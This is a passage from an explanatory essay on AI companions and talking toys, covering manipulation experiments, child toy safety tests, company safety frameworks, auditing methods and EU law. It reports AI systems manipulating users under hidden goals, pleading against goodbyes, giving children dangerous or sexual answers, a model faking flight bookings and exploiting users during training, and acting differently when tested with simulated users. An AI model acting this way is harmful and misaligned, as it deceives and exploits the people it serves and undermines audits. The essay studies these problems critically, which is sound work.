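Subscriptions don't discourage flattery, because they reward companies for whatever makes people renew, and people say they are more likely to return to a sycophantic chatbot. OpenAI's promise to give weight to long-term satisfaction improves on counting thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, but a user can be satisfied for years with a companion that never disagrees.

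Selling ads gives a company reasons both for and against hiding sponsored content in answers. OpenAI reported in March that its ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust, and it says on its help page that it does not optimise for time spent. A business that earns $1 billion a year from labelled ads has a lot to lose if it is caught hiding sponsored content. But some of its more than 100,000 customers would presumably pay extra for that, and they can get an idea of what it might be worth from the book experiment.

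Most of these restraints work only if users notice. A message about grabbing the user's arm made people want to quit the app, but the "one more thing" message didn't. Velez and colleagues' hidden arguments made users like their assistant only slightly less. A company that tests many versions of its companion and keeps whichever loses the fewest customers will tend to drop the crude tactics and keep the ones users don't mind. This could happen without anyone at the company deciding to manipulate people.

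## Children and talking toys

An adult who feels that a companion is pushing too hard can complain or cancel, but a four-year-old is unlikely to notice the pressure and is not the one paying. So people who doubt that chatbots will swing elections can still worry about what a talking toy might teach a child.

The main reasons not to be alarmed about AI's influence on adults are weaker for young children. Simon and Altay argue that people check new claims against what they already know and ask whether the source means well. Young children know less and depend on trusting the people who look after them. Fairplay, an American children's advocacy group, warns in its *AI Toys Advisory* (2025) that children may learn to trust a toy in the same way, because they can't yet tell what is real from what is manufactured. Adults also hear other opinions from colleagues and the news, while a toddler hears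 most things from a few people at home. The argument that people should be free to choose their influences doesn't apply to a child whose parents chose the toy.

In CapRadio's *Study warns AI toys pose unacceptable risks to young children* (2026), Robbie Torney, who runs AI assessments at Common Sense Media, describes magical thinking as normal and healthy when children aged five and under play with ordinary toys. A child talking to an ordinary teddy bear makes up both sides of the conversation, whereas an AI toy's replies come from a company's software.

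None of this proves that children do what toys tell them, and the early experiments suggest that they often don't.

### A doll and three robots

In *My Doll Says It's OK*, Williams, Breazeal and colleagues (2018) tested whether a talking doll could change children's judgements and get them to break a rule. Forty children aged 4 to 10 each watched five short videos on a tablet and said whether a behaviour was OK. Two videos were about moral issues (teasing and hitting another child), and three were about conventions, such as standing up during story time.

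The child then played noughts and crosses with a partner, heard the partner say that everything was OK, and answered again. For 12 children the partner was My Friend Cayla, a commercial doll that a researcher secretly operated from a phone. For 14 it was an adult, and the other 14 had no partner.

The doll seemed to change some moral answers. Children who heard it were more likely than those with no partner to decide that teasing or hitting was OK after all, but it had no detectable effect on their answers about conventions. The adult clearly affected answers about conventions, with no detectable effect on moral ones. The median child changed a fifth of their answers with the doll and two-fifths with the adult.

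The moral result depends on a few children, because at least half of those with the doll changed neither moral answer. If the doll had no effect, a difference this large would occur by chance about one time in 30, and the researchers made several comparisons, which made a chance result more likely. Some children may also have been experimenting. One stared at the doll after it approved of teasing, disagreed with it, and then agreed with it on the next three questions.

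The doll had almost no success in getting children to disobey. A researcher gave each child a box with a treat inside, asked them not to look, and left the room for up to five minutes. Once a minute, the child's partner, either an adult or the doll, encouraged the child to open it. Six of the 12 children paired with an adult gave in. The eight paired with the doll waited 4 minutes 58 seconds on average, slightly longer than children left alone. One of the eight moved the box out of the doll's reach and told it that it was being very naughty.

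What children said about the doll didn't predict how they behaved. One child who rated it as always truthful never went along with it. This is a reason to be cautious about studies that only ask children whether they trust or like a toy.

Vollmer, Read and colleagues (2018), in *Children conform, adults resist*, used the psychologist Solomon Asch's test of peer pressure. Participants say aloud which of three lines is as long as a fourth, after everyone else in the room has answered. The right answer is easy to see, but in 12 of the 18 rounds the others all give the same wrong answer. Here the others were either three people or three 58-centimetre-tall humanoid robots.

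The 20 adults who sat with people made significantly more mistakes than the 20 who took the test alone. Another 20 adults sat with the robots and did as well as those who were alone. The researchers then tested 43 children aged 7 to 9, who were influenced by the robots. According to the University of Plymouth's announcement, children who took the test alone got 87% right, and those with the robots got 75% right. Of the wrong answers, 74% matched the robots'.

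A drop of 12 percentage points is substantial when the right answer is plainly visible, though the children still resisted most of the time. The experiment didn't test children alongside other children, so it can't show whether robots are more or less persuasive than classmates. Vollmer and colleagues also acknowledge that the children may have been deferring to the adult in charge, who treated the robots as fellow participants. A critic in The Next Web (2018) pointed out that the robots looked and sounded like children, which could explain why adults ignored them.

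Both experiments are now mainly of historical interest because the machines repeated fixed lines, gave no reasons and were new to the children. A toy that runs on a language model can answer a child who asks why, and can raise the subject again the next day. Williams and colleagues expected influence to grow with time spent together, and thought that a toy with an adult's voice would have more influence than one that looked and sounded like a toddler. Either prediction could be wrong. Children who have owned a toy for months may have learned how often it talks nonsense, which could reduce its influence.

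### When toys had scripts

In 2016, American consumer groups complained to the Federal Trade Commission that the talking doll My Friend Cayla promoted Disney products in its ready-made lines. In one, the doll said its favourite film was *The Little Mermaid*. A four-year-old would probably hear this as a friend talking about films, though an adult might recognise it as advertising. Germany banned the doll in February 2017 because anyone nearby could connect to it by Bluetooth without a password and listen to the child. The regulator classed it as a hidden surveillance device and told parents to destroy it.

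Mattel's Hello Barbie, launched in 2015, had about 8,000 lines of prewritten dialogue. The main objection was about privacy, because the doll sent recordings of children's speech to a company's servers. But a parent or regulator with a copy of the script could have checked everything the doll might say, including any praise for other Mattel toys. A toy that runs on a language model has no such script, so testers have to talk to it to see what it says.

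### Affection and goodbyes

Common Sense Media's *AI Risk Assessment* (January 2026) tested three toys, Grem, Bondu and Miko 3, by talking to them through accounts set up for children aged 6 to 13. The toys readily returned affection. When a tester asked Miko 3 whether it liked talking to them as much as they liked talking to it, it replied, "Not as much as I like you." When a tester confessed a crush on Miko 3, it described itself blushing and said it wished it could hold hands. Bondu responded to worries about overuse with "I'm real as your friend".

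Most of these replies followed a tester's own declaration of love or trust, so they are clearer evidence that the toys don't discourage attachment than that they encourage it unprompted. When a tester using an account for a six-year-old ignored Bondu, it sent several follow-up messages to restart the conversation, which is better evidence of unprompted encouragement.

The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested talking toys in 2025. When testers said they had to go, two of the toys at times discouraged them from leaving (quoted in FlowingData, 2025). These replies resemble the farewell tactics in companion apps for adults. The testers were adult researchers, so the tests can't show whether a child would stay longer or feel guilty about leaving.

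Toy companies have a financial reason to encourage attachment, and they can profit from it without changing a child's opinions. Common Sense Media found that some toys promoted as always available limited free use to 30 hours a month. That is about an hour a day, so many children would never reach the limit, but those most attached to the toy would. Their parents would then have to choose between paying and dealing with an upset child.

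*Report calls for AI toy safety standards to protect young children* (Goodacre and Gibson, 2026) describes a study in which Cambridge researchers filmed 14 young children at London children's centres playing with Gabbo, a soft toy from Curio. They then interviewed each child and a parent, using a drawing activity to help the child. Children hugged and kissed the toy and said they loved it, and one suggested a game of hide-and-seek. Children also hug toys that can't talk, and Goodacre cautions that the responses to Gabbo may just be vivid imagination.

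Gabbo's failing was closer to coldness. When a five-year-old said they loved it, the toy replied with a reminder to "ensure interactions adhere to the guidelines provided". When a three-year-old said "I'm sad", it misheard, said it was a happy little bot and suggested carrying on with the fun. Another child offered it an imaginary present, and it said it couldn't open presents and changed the subject.

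Grem, which told a tester it would always be available, is also a Curio toy. Curio's toys therefore gave both gushing and bureaucratic replies, though on different occasions and to different prompts. Being brushed off could be worse for a sad three-year-old than being flattered. Goodacre worries that children will take their feelings to the toy instead of an adult and get no comfort from either. That would change a child's life more than a new opinion about a film would, but the researchers saw each child meet the toy for the first time, so they could not observe whether it happens.

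### Dangerous advice and politics

In its tests, Common Sense Media judged 27% of the toys' outputs inappropriate for children. When a supposed eight-year-old asked for more places to jump from, Miko 3 suggested a tree, a bench, "your roof, or a window", and added a reminder to be safe. Bondu responded well to a series of statements about self-harm and flagged them for a parent, but then gave guidance about hazardous household chemicals without flagging it.

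These are serious failures, but the testers asked many questions specifically to find problems, so the 27% is not the share of bad replies a child would hear in ordinary play. Common Sense Media compares the figure with a poll in which only 4% of parents whose children used AI toys said the toy had said something inappropriate, and concludes that the true rate is much higher. The figures aren't directly comparable, because the 27% is a share of replies to testers and the 4% is a share of parents. A parent could report a toy that gave thousands of harmless replies and one terrible one. Parents probably do miss a lot, though, since a third of those whose children used the toys were unsure whether the toy had said anything inappropriate.

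In December, Marketplace's *Some AI toys may be unsafe for kids, report finds* (2026) described research for Common Sense Media's Youth AI Safety Institute in which a team tried more than 600 prompts and found more than a quarter of the outputs inappropriate. This result is so close to January's that the two may partly describe the same tests, so counting it as separate confirmation would be unwise.

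PIRG's latest tests had more mixed results. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) reports that the group tested seven toys this autumn. Two of them, GoLabs' AI Panda and Alilo's Smart AI Bunny, gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects. The panda gave a ten-point list of places to look for knives. Alilo markets the bunny for children as young as three. The bunny also failed in 2025, after which Alilo promised a rigorous review.

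But FoloToy's Kumma bear, which had discussed sex at length in 2025, now cut off inappropriate conversations, even long ones. FoloToy had suspended sales after the first tests. Its improvement suggests that makers can fix much of this problem when bad publicity costs them money. The two toys that failed became less reliable the longer a conversation lasted. A quick check in a shop or laboratory would miss this, but the toys are meant for long conversations.

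NBC News reported in December 2025 that Miiloo, a plush toy from a Chinese company, described Taiwan as an inalienable part of China when a tester asked whether it was a country. This is the closest the toy tests have come to the political influence that people worry AI companions could have. The answer matches the Chinese government's position, and most likely the toy's language model learned it in training or had instructions to give it. Either could happen without anyone at the toy company planning to persuade foreign children.

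Few five-year-olds ask about Taiwan, so few would hear this answer, and the tests don't show that any child believed it. Toys could have more influence on subjects that come up often, such as which cartoon is best, whether boys can play with dolls, or what to do when a parent says no. Parents would often hear about what the toy said and could disagree, but this is less likely when it talks to a child alone in a bedroom.

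### What the toys record

According to Common Sense Media, the toys collect voice recordings, transcripts, times of use, the child's emotional tone, and guesses about the child's interests and development. PIRG found that two toys, Curio's Grok rocket and Ropet's robotic pet, listened to nearby conversations whenever they were switched on. The robotic pet also unexpectedly took photos of a researcher, even in a mode that Ropet claims prevents new photos.

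In KTVU's *Experts warn against AI toys for kids*, Curio defends its practices, saying it gets parents' consent before processing data, keeps transcripts for only 90 days and lets parents delete them at any time. These measures offer some protection, but a talkative child can still produce a long record in 90 days, and that record can leak.

Data from talking toys has leaked both before and after language models became common. In 2017, the security researcher Troy Hunt revealed that CloudPets, stuffed animals that let families exchange voice messages, had exposed the details of more than 800,000 accounts and about two million recordings. In January 2026, Wired reported that two security researchers could read more than 50,000 transcripts of children's conversations with Bondu toys just by signing in to the company's website with a Google account. Bondu fixed the flaw quickly and said it had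 found no sign that anyone else had used it.

A stranger who knows a child's name, favourite snack and best friend could use these details to win the child's trust in person, even if the toy isn't persuasive. It is less clear whether the details would make the toy more persuasive, since personal data made chatbots' arguments only slightly more persuasive to adults. But children seldom argue about policy. They choose between characters, games and sweets, which are matters of taste, like the novels in the experiment on sponsored books.

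Some toys on sale could draw on a child's trust in family members. In November, more than 155 child-safety groups and experts sent Amazon and eBay a letter describing products advertised as able to copy a family member's voice. A grandmother's recorded bedtime story is harmless enough, but a language model speaking in her voice could give a child advice that she never gave, and the child would have good reason to believe it.

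### What the tests leave out

The toy tests examine what toys produce, and the Cambridge study examined how children react in a first meeting. Neither measured whether a toy changed what a child believed, wanted or did afterwards. Some conclusions go further than the evidence. In the Common Sense Media poll, 63% of parents expected AI toys to affect traditional play, and the risk assessment states that testing confirmed the concern. But tests by adults can't show whether a child would otherwise have been building a den, watching television or doing something else.

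A study of persuasion could be quite gentle. Researchers could have a toy mention now and then that it liked one of two unfamiliar cartoon characters, and later let each child choose a sticker of either. They would compare these children with others whose toys never mentioned the characters, and with a third group who heard the same preference from an older child. Suppose half of the children would pick that character anyway. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise to 60%, the researchers would need about

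(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.6 × 0.4) ÷ 0.1² ≈ 385 children in each group.

Williams and colleagues had 12 with their doll.

Testing the larger fears would take years of observation. Researchers would have to follow children from about the age of three into primary school and record their language, their friendships, how they handle disagreement and whom they go to when upset. Comparing owners with non-owners would mislead, because a lonely child or a child with busy parents may be more likely to get a talking toy. Researchers could instead recruit families who already want a toy, give one to a randomly chosen half and make the others wait a year. The comparison would end when the second half got their toys, so it would measure effects on a year of development but not on adolescence. R.J. Cross, PIRG's lead researcher, thinks the full long-term effects won't be known until the first children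 raised with AI companions have grown up.

### The case for better toys

Parents are interested in these products, mostly for learning. Common Sense Media's *AI in the Toy Box* (2026) reports that nearly half of parents polled had bought or considered buying one, and 70% said that helping their child learn was extremely or very important. Only about a fifth wanted the toy to be a companion, and 56% specifically did not. Most (83%) were at least moderately concerned about the collection of personal information, and 42% wanted the toy to save no data at all, which would rule out a toy that remembers earlier conversations.

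Talking toys could plausibly help children. Most of the parents and educators in the Cambridge study thought the toys could develop children's communication skills, and one parent was ready to buy Gabbo as soon as it went on sale. According to The National (2025), even PIRG sees potential in chatbots that give children personalised help alongside teachers and parents. Common Sense Media found that toys can encourage curiosity and build stories around a child's own ideas when the voice recognition works.

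The influence that worries people could also be useful. Williams and colleagues cite earlier research in which robots encouraged children to be curious and to believe that they could improve through effort. Most parents would welcome a toy that could persuade a child to try a hard puzzle. But the evidence for benefits from today's toys, like the evidence for harm, lacks measured outcomes. Parents' hopes don't show that children learn from the toys, and Common Sense Media found no evidence that AI toys teach better than ordinary toys or time with a parent.

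Because of this uncertainty, the groups that wrote to Amazon and eBay want the shops to stop selling the toys until independent tests show they are safe, and some American states have moved to ban sales. The researchers Goodacre and Gibson instead recommend regulation, with limits on how far toys encourage children to befriend or confide in them, clearer privacy policies, safety labels, and tighter control over which companies can build AI models into toys. They also advise parents to keep the toys in shared rooms and join in.

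The failures in PIRG's tests support stopping sales of the toys that failed. They are weaker grounds for banning the whole category, because Kumma improved within a year. The concern about friendship is harder to resolve with better filters, because a toy can be polite, accurate and free of sexual content and still tell a six-year-old that it is a real friend. Common Sense Media advises against any AI toy for children of five and under, but accepts that a better design is possible in theory. Such a toy would have to avoid encouraging emotional dependence, support children's relationships with people and make clear that it is a machine. It could still answer questions about dinosaurs, which is closer to what most parents in the poll wanted than companionship.

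## Safeguards in design and testing

Before releasing a companion or a toy, a developer can test how often the model tries to manipulate people and how often it changes what they believe or do. A low score on one test does not guarantee a low score on the other.

### Tactics and effects

In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, Akbulut and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Each person rated a public policy, an investment or a food supplement on a scale from 0 to 100, then rated it again after learning more about it. About a third learned from cards that favoured one side, and the others talked to the model for at least five exchanges. One version had a hidden goal, such as winning support for the policy, and instructions not to deceive anyone. The other had instructions to pursue its goal with particular manipulative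 tactics.

The table shows the share of people who switched from the opposite side to the side that the cards or the model favoured.

| Subject | Cards | Model with a hidden goal | Model told to manipulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public policy | 31% | 46% | 49% |
| Investment | 35% | 62% | 65% |
| Food supplement | 46% | 41% | 55% |

The model also affected what some people did. About 60% of those who discussed investments with it put a small bonus into their chosen strategy, compared with 52% of those who read cards. It persuaded more people to sign a petition, but its effect on donations could be due to chance. For supplements, the model with only a hidden goal did no better than the cards. Participants found it repetitive on supplements, possibly because its safety training made it cautious about health. The supplement cards, which imitated customer reviews, were also unusually persuasive.

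The researchers had another language model search the policy conversations for eight manipulative tactics, including appeals to fear and guilt, false urgency, and attempts to make people doubt their own perception. It found at least one tactic in 30.3% of replies from the model told to manipulate and in 8.8% of replies from the other version. Yet the two versions had about the same effect on people's policy views. Conversations with appeals to fear or guilt tended to produce less change, though the model may have used guilt when it was already failing to persuade.

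If manipulation wrongs people even when it fails, the 8.8% is worrying, because nobody had told that version to use these tactics. In separate tests with simulated users, tactics appeared in 1.9% of replies when the model's job was to help people decide, and in 22.3% when it had a hidden goal. An operator who tells a companion only to favour a sponsor may therefore get manipulation as well.

However, tactics are difficult to count. The model used to count them was right in 95% of clear cases, but matched human judgements in only 57% of a set chosen to include difficult ones. Results for Indian participants differed from those for British or American participants in 22 of 24 comparisons. The study did not cover companionship, romance, speech or heavy personalisation, so a model could pass this test and still manipulate someone who has confided in it for a year.

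### What the laboratories have promised

Google DeepMind (2025) added harmful manipulation to its safety framework in September 2025. The current version, *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), sets the threshold for harmful manipulation at a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in high-stakes settings, where severe harm is reasonably likely to result. Before releasing such a model to the public, the company would need safeguards and a documented argument that they were adequate. The company calls the threshold exploratory, gives no numerical value for it and decides for itself whether a model has crossed it. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside review, criticises the framework for relying on internal judgement with little external accountability.

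Persuasion was one of four dangers tracked in the first version of OpenAI's safety framework, but OpenAI removed it in the April 2025 update (*Preparedness Framework*, 2025). The new version covers only harms on the scale of thousands of deaths or serious injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The danger must also be plausible, measurable, new, and either immediate or irreversible. OpenAI concluded that persuasion did not meet these criteria, but did not say which ones it failed. It argued that many of the problems need solutions across society, and said it would deal with persuasion through rules for its models' behaviour, a ban on using its tools for political campaigning or lobbying, and investigations of misuse. Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe told Fortune (2025) that it remained to be seen how this would work in politics.

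The decision is defensible under OpenAI's own criteria, since a gradual change of opinion is neither immediate nor irreversible. It is harder to justify leaving persuasion off the framework's second list, which covers dangers that do not meet those criteria but need more research. OpenAI does include harmful manipulation in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a separate document written to comply with Californian and European rules. There, it sets no levels for manipulation and prefers monitoring after release to testing beforehand. Its examples are influence operations, election interference and similar campaigns, which are very different from a companion persuading one lonely person not to leave.

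Rules for a model's everyday behaviour are more relevant to companions. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), which sets out how the company wants its models to behave, acknowledges that the models people use do not yet fully follow it.

Anthropic also has a framework for severe dangers, which has covered harmful manipulation since December 2025, according to its *Voluntary Commitments*. In its rules for its model Claude, Anthropic generally ranks honesty and ethics above helpfulness to users and the businesses that build products on the model. If a companion company told Claude to deceive users for a sponsor, Claude should therefore put honesty first. *Claude's Constitution* generally favours good judgement over strict rules, but acknowledges that judgement is less predictable and harder to evaluate. A model with good judgement might distinguish real concern from emotional pressure better than any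 fixed rule, but an outside tester can check a rule such as "never ask a user to stay" much more easily than good judgement.

These are all the companies' own policies, and none binds a companion company that runs a freely available model from another developer.

### Keeping confidences out of the sales pitch

One way to protect users is to keep what they confide away from any system used for advertising or campaigning. Ruth's companion could use its notes about her son's asthma when talking to her about him, but the software that chooses adverts could not read them. The company would also have to keep sponsors' instructions away from the model that reads the notes, because otherwise the companion itself could use the notes to make the sponsors' pitch. ChatGPT's advertising system is only partly separated from what users confide, because it can draw on their past chats and memories.

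None of the experiments described so far tested this kind of separation. Judging by the experiments on personal data, it would do little to weaken a political argument, though it might matter more for purchases. There is a case for it even without those effects. Ruth mentioned the asthma because she wanted comfort, and separation would stop the company from trying to use it against her, even if the attempt would have failed.

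Advertisers could still learn about users despite the separation. If Ruth clicks on an advert for inhalers, the advertiser can guess why. A model could also learn to exploit personal information during training. In Williams and colleagues' experiment, a simulated therapist learned from descriptions of its users which ones would reward bad advice. A company would therefore also need to avoid rewarding such exploitation in training. Users can't see whether these safeguards are in place, and a new owner could remove them.

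A company could also store less information about users. It might delete notes after a month, refuse to record certain subjects, or ask users to approve each note. This would leave less data to steal and could reduce flattery, since models agreed inappropriately more often when given a short profile of the user. It probably wouldn't prevent attachment, because memory made little difference to how close people felt to a chatbot in the two trials that tested it.

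Deleting a companion's stored information about a user can harm that user. The companion might ask after the user's father because it no longer has the note that he died. If the user has told it never to suggest wine because she is trying to stop drinking, deleting that request would make the companion more dangerous, but keeping it means storing a weakness that an advertiser might exploit. A company could store the instruction without the reason, although the instruction alone reveals a lot.

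### Goodbyes without guilt

A ban on pleading is simpler. The company can tell the model not to make users feel guilty about leaving, reward it in training for accepting goodbyes, and test the result by sending thousands of farewells. The wellness app Flourish has passed a test of this kind, though one app is not enough evidence to tell whether such a rule would hurt a competitor's profits. A ban that covered only guilt would miss the "one more thing" message, which kept people chatting longest in De Freitas and colleagues' experiment.

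The rule also needs exceptions. If a user's goodbye sounds like a suicide note, the companion should not just say goodbye back. Training against one tactic can also produce another. When the flight-booking model could no longer fake bookings, it learned to talk customers out of their trips.

A second model could read each message before the conversation continues and catch what the rules miss. *Response and Prompt Evaluation to Prevent Parasocial Relationships with Chatbots* (Rath, Armstrong and Gorman, 2025) tested this on 30 invented conversations. Ten showed a user forming a one-sided attachment to a chatbot, ten contained flattery without attachment, and ten contained neither. After every message, the researchers asked Claude five times whether the conversation so far showed a one-sided attachment.

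When the screen required all five answers to be yes, it caught all ten attached users, typically within the first three messages, and raised no false alarms. When it required only three yes answers, it also blocked six of the ten flattering conversations. When it required only one, it blocked nine of the flattering conversations and three of the ordinary ones.

The perfect score is encouraging, but the test was tiny. A method that misses about a quarter of cases could still catch ten out of ten, and one with a false-alarm rate as high as 14% could still raise none in 20. Claude also wrote the conversations, so it may have been matching its own depiction of attachment. Real attachment may develop more slowly and be less obvious. Rath and colleagues estimate that the method processes about ten times as much text as an ordinary chatbot, which would be expensive for a free app.

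Even when the alarm is correct, an unkind response could make things worse. Four of the ten conversations triggered the alarm because of something the user had written, so blocking them would cut users off for showing affection. The toy Gabbo handled affection badly when it answered a five-year-old's declaration of love by citing its guidelines. Rath and colleagues suggest rephrasing replies instead of ending the conversation, but they did not test this. The screen also checks only for attachment, so it could let a sponsored recipe through.

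### Labels, warnings and lessons

*Train Yourself as an LLM* (Fan, Ge and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research in which labeling messages as AI-generated did not reliably make them less persuasive. This is unsurprising for companions, whose users generally know they are talking to software but may not know that someone has told it to change their minds.

A warning about that possibility seems to work better. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans discuss politics with a chatbot that tried to change their opinions. Some first read four sentences explaining that language models can have instructions to persuade or manipulate and may present only one side. The researchers estimate that warnings reduced the change in opinion by 48%, with a plausible range of 37% to 60%.

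The reduction looks smaller when measured in points. People who saw no warning moved by an average of 8.4 points on a 100-point scale, and warnings reduced the change by about 2 points, which suggests they cut it by about a quarter. The two calculations weight the topics and studies differently, so warnings may offer less protection where the chatbot is most persuasive.

Some participants also learned which side the chatbot would argue for, but this gave no detectable extra protection. Warnings did not significantly reduce people's trust in AI generally, which is useful because a warning that made people distrust everything would also make them ignore good advice. Orchinik and Rand did not test whether the warnings weaken helpful persuasion, such as talking someone out of a conspiracy theory.

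Fan and colleagues tested a longer lesson in which people played the part of a language model in training, predicting the next word, imitating example answers and choosing the replies that would earn the highest reward. The control group watched a video about the history of AI. Both groups then talked to a chatbot that asked for a charitable donation, tried to get money from them for no good reason, or steered them towards a particular hotel.

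Among the 274 participants, the odds of giving in were 42% lower after the lesson. If half of the control group gave in, about 37% of those who took the lesson would give in. The estimate is very uncertain, and the true reduction in the odds could be anywhere from almost nothing to about two-thirds. Among those who paid, people who had taken the lesson gave more to the charity and less to the chatbot with no good cause. This may reflect better judgement, but these groups were small.

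Both experiments tested people shortly after the warning or lesson, with a chatbot they had just met. A companion user might read the warning on the first day and forget it by the hundredth. Users who saw it every evening might start to skip it. Someone who has grown fond of a companion may also decide that the warning applies only to other people's chatbots. Young children couldn't use either safeguard without an adult's help.

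The company showing the warning may also be doing the persuading. Even if the company is honest and the warnings work well, users are still left to defend themselves, as Klenk feared. Limiting a chatbot to messages of human length and speed puts the burden on the company instead, but many companions already write short messages.

### Auditing a private conversation

Outside auditors can look for hidden influence by asking a companion the same questions many times and comparing the answers. Suppose it recommends a certain curry paste in 20% of its answers about dinner, and a secret deal raises this to 24%. To have an 80% chance of detecting the change, auditors would need about

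(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.24 × 0.76) ÷ 0.04² ≈ 1,680 answers before the deal and as many after it.

Software could easily collect many responses from new accounts, so Kokotajlo's "very slight tilt" can be easy to detect across them if it applies to every user.

The deal would be much harder to detect if it applied only to some people. If it affected only the 2% of users whom the company considered most receptive, the average would rise by 0.08 points instead of 4, and detecting that would take nearly four million answers each time. Even that figure assumes that 2% of the auditors' accounts looked receptive, but new accounts would have no history to make them look that way.

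The model receives Ruth's question about dinner along with a year of notes. It might recommend the paste only when she is tired and has mentioned money, and the recommendation might look like ordinary kindness. Auditors who typed her question into a new account would get a different answer. They also could not see whether she had begun checking every decision with the companion, because no single reply would show that change in her behaviour.

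Drawing on work at the UK's AI Security Institute, Gausen (2025) similarly argues in *Measuring AI Systems’ Ability to Influence Humans* that tests of a model's replies alone cannot measure its effect on people, because influence depends on who the user is, how long they have been talking and where the system is used. Gausen prefers randomised trials with human participants, but also lists monitoring real conversations as a way to see what happens after release.

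Auditors could invent a history for a test account and have another model play the user. But a chatbot can behave differently with simulated users than with real people. In a study by Akbulut and colleagues, when Gemini had instructions to manipulate, 64.5% of its replies to simulated users contained manipulative tactics, more than twice the rate with real people. An invented history would also contain only the vulnerabilities the auditors thought to include.

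Real conversation histories would be better evidence, but they contain the secrets that users most want to protect, and other people's secrets too. Users could volunteer their records, though people with the most painful ones might be the least willing. Strict privacy measures also limit what auditors can check. If a company deletes conversations after 30 days, nobody can check how its companion's advice changed over a year. Encryption that keeps a company's own staff from reading conversations also keeps auditors from reading them.

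Part of the check could run without anyone reading the conversations. Software inside the company could replay a sample of them with the sponsor's instructions or the user's notes removed, and report only how often the recommendations changed. Auditors would have to trust that the company had given them a fair sample and the version of the model that people use.

They could also inspect the company's system prompts, sponsorship contracts and training rewards, which shouldn't contain any user's secrets. Those records would show a deal with the curry-paste maker, but they might not show a habit the model learned in training, such as pleading with lonely users, because nobody would have had to write it down.

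## Laws on companions, toys and manipulation

California will require outside audits of companion chatbots, but only for children's safety, with the first due by January 2029. Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 126 chatbot bills introduced in 37 American states this year. The American laws that have passed mostly require or forbid particular behaviour, whether or not it changes anyone's mind, and the strictest protect only children. The European Union has a broader rule against manipulation, but a company breaks it only if it does serious damage.

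### Manipulative techniques

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act, which has applied since February 2025, forbids companies to sell or use an AI system that deploys "purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques". The ban applies only if the technique is intended to distort someone's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision. The technique must also lead them to a decision that they would not otherwise have made and that causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm.

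A companion might beg a user, Ruth, not to cancel her subscription, saying it will be lonely without her. A false claim to have feelings is arguably a deceptive technique, and it may well change her decision. But if she stays three more months at $10 a month, she loses $30, which few regulators would call significant harm. They might call the harm significant if the companion had also urged her to stop seeing her family.

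A regulator would not have to prove that anyone at the company meant to manipulate the user. A report on companions, written by a Sciences Po law clinic with BEUC, the European consumers' organisation, explains that the European Commission's guidelines tie the word "purposefully" to the product's intended use, not to the developer's intentions. A plea that emerged from training could therefore count as purposeful even if nobody wrote it.

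BEUC objects mainly to the requirement of significant harm. The guidelines accept that psychological harm can count, along with physical and financial harm, but BEUC argues that the threshold often excludes psychological harm in practice. Judging by the guidelines' examples, a companion is prohibited when it causes dependency that could end in self-harm or violence. BEUC is right that this permits manipulation up to a certain level, but a law with fines of up to 7% of a company's worldwide turnover needs some threshold. Otherwise it would also cover a fitness app that makes people feel guilty about skipping a run.

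It may be just as hard to show that someone would otherwise have decided differently. In the experiment on e-books, 61.2% of people chose a sponsored book after talking to the openly persuasive chatbot, compared with 22.4% of those who used a search page. So among the chatbot users who chose a sponsored book, at least

(61.2 − 22.4) ÷ 61.2 ≈ 63%

would have chosen an unsponsored one on the search page. Nobody can tell which people those were. Article 5 also covers distortion of a group's behaviour, so a regulator might rely on figures like these, but a single customer could not.

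Article 5 is therefore most useful if companions influence people as strongly as critics fear, and it will seldom apply if the effects are mostly small, as sceptics believe. It also does little to address the view that exploiting trust is itself wrong, because a company can exploit trust without causing significant harm.

A separate part of Article 5 forbids exploiting vulnerabilities, but only those due to age, disability, or a specific social or economic situation. BEUC concludes from the guidelines that loneliness is not covered, although lonely people are among the most likely customers for AI companions. Targeting people because they are very poor could break the rule, but targeting the recently bereaved probably would not.

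European consumer law has a lower threshold than the AI Act because it does not require significant harm. The Unfair Commercial Practices Directive forbids misleading or aggressive practices that are likely to make people take a commercial decision they would not otherwise take. A company can break it by failing to reveal a commercial purpose, which can be misleading, or by knowingly exploiting a misfortune serious enough to impair a customer's judgement, which can be aggressive. A companion that recommends a curry paste without mentioning the manufacturer's payment is therefore much more likely to break this law than the AI Act.

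The directive's usual test is how a practice would affect an average consumer, who is assumed to be reasonably well informed. BEUC argues that this test does not account for how much more power a platform has than its users, and that the directive fails to cover manipulative design. It wants the Digital Fairness Act, a consumer law that the European Commission has been preparing, to ban addictive features and exploitative personalisation. The directive also covers only commercial decisions, so it would not help a user whose companion steered her towards a political candidate or encouraged her to distance herself from her sister.

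### What a company may do with a confidence

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires a company to have a legal basis, such as consent, for each use of personal data. Consent must be freely given, specific and informed, and people must be able to withdraw it without being disadvantaged. Some kinds of data, including data about health and political opinions, have stronger protection, and a company that relies on consent to use them must get explicit consent.

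In principle, this prevents much of what people fear. If Ruth's companion used information about her son's asthma to sell her an air purifier, the company would need a legal basis for that use as well as for using the information to comfort her. The information is also her son's personal data, and he hasn't agreed to any use of it.

It can be hard to tell which legal category a remark to a companion falls into. "I can't face the ward tomorrow" might be a complaint about work or a sign of depression. A company can hardly interrupt to ask for explicit consent, so it has an incentive to ask once, at the start, for permission to use everything. BEUC doubts that people in distress can give meaningful consent. Withdrawing consent is also difficult. The law entitles Ruth to do so without detriment, but a companion that may no longer use her notes will seem to have forgotten her, which would feel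 like a detriment.

Companies can also rely on their "legitimate interests" instead of consent, which BEUC considers too broad a justification for training models on intimate conversations. Deleting the record of a conversation does not remove anything a model has memorised from it.

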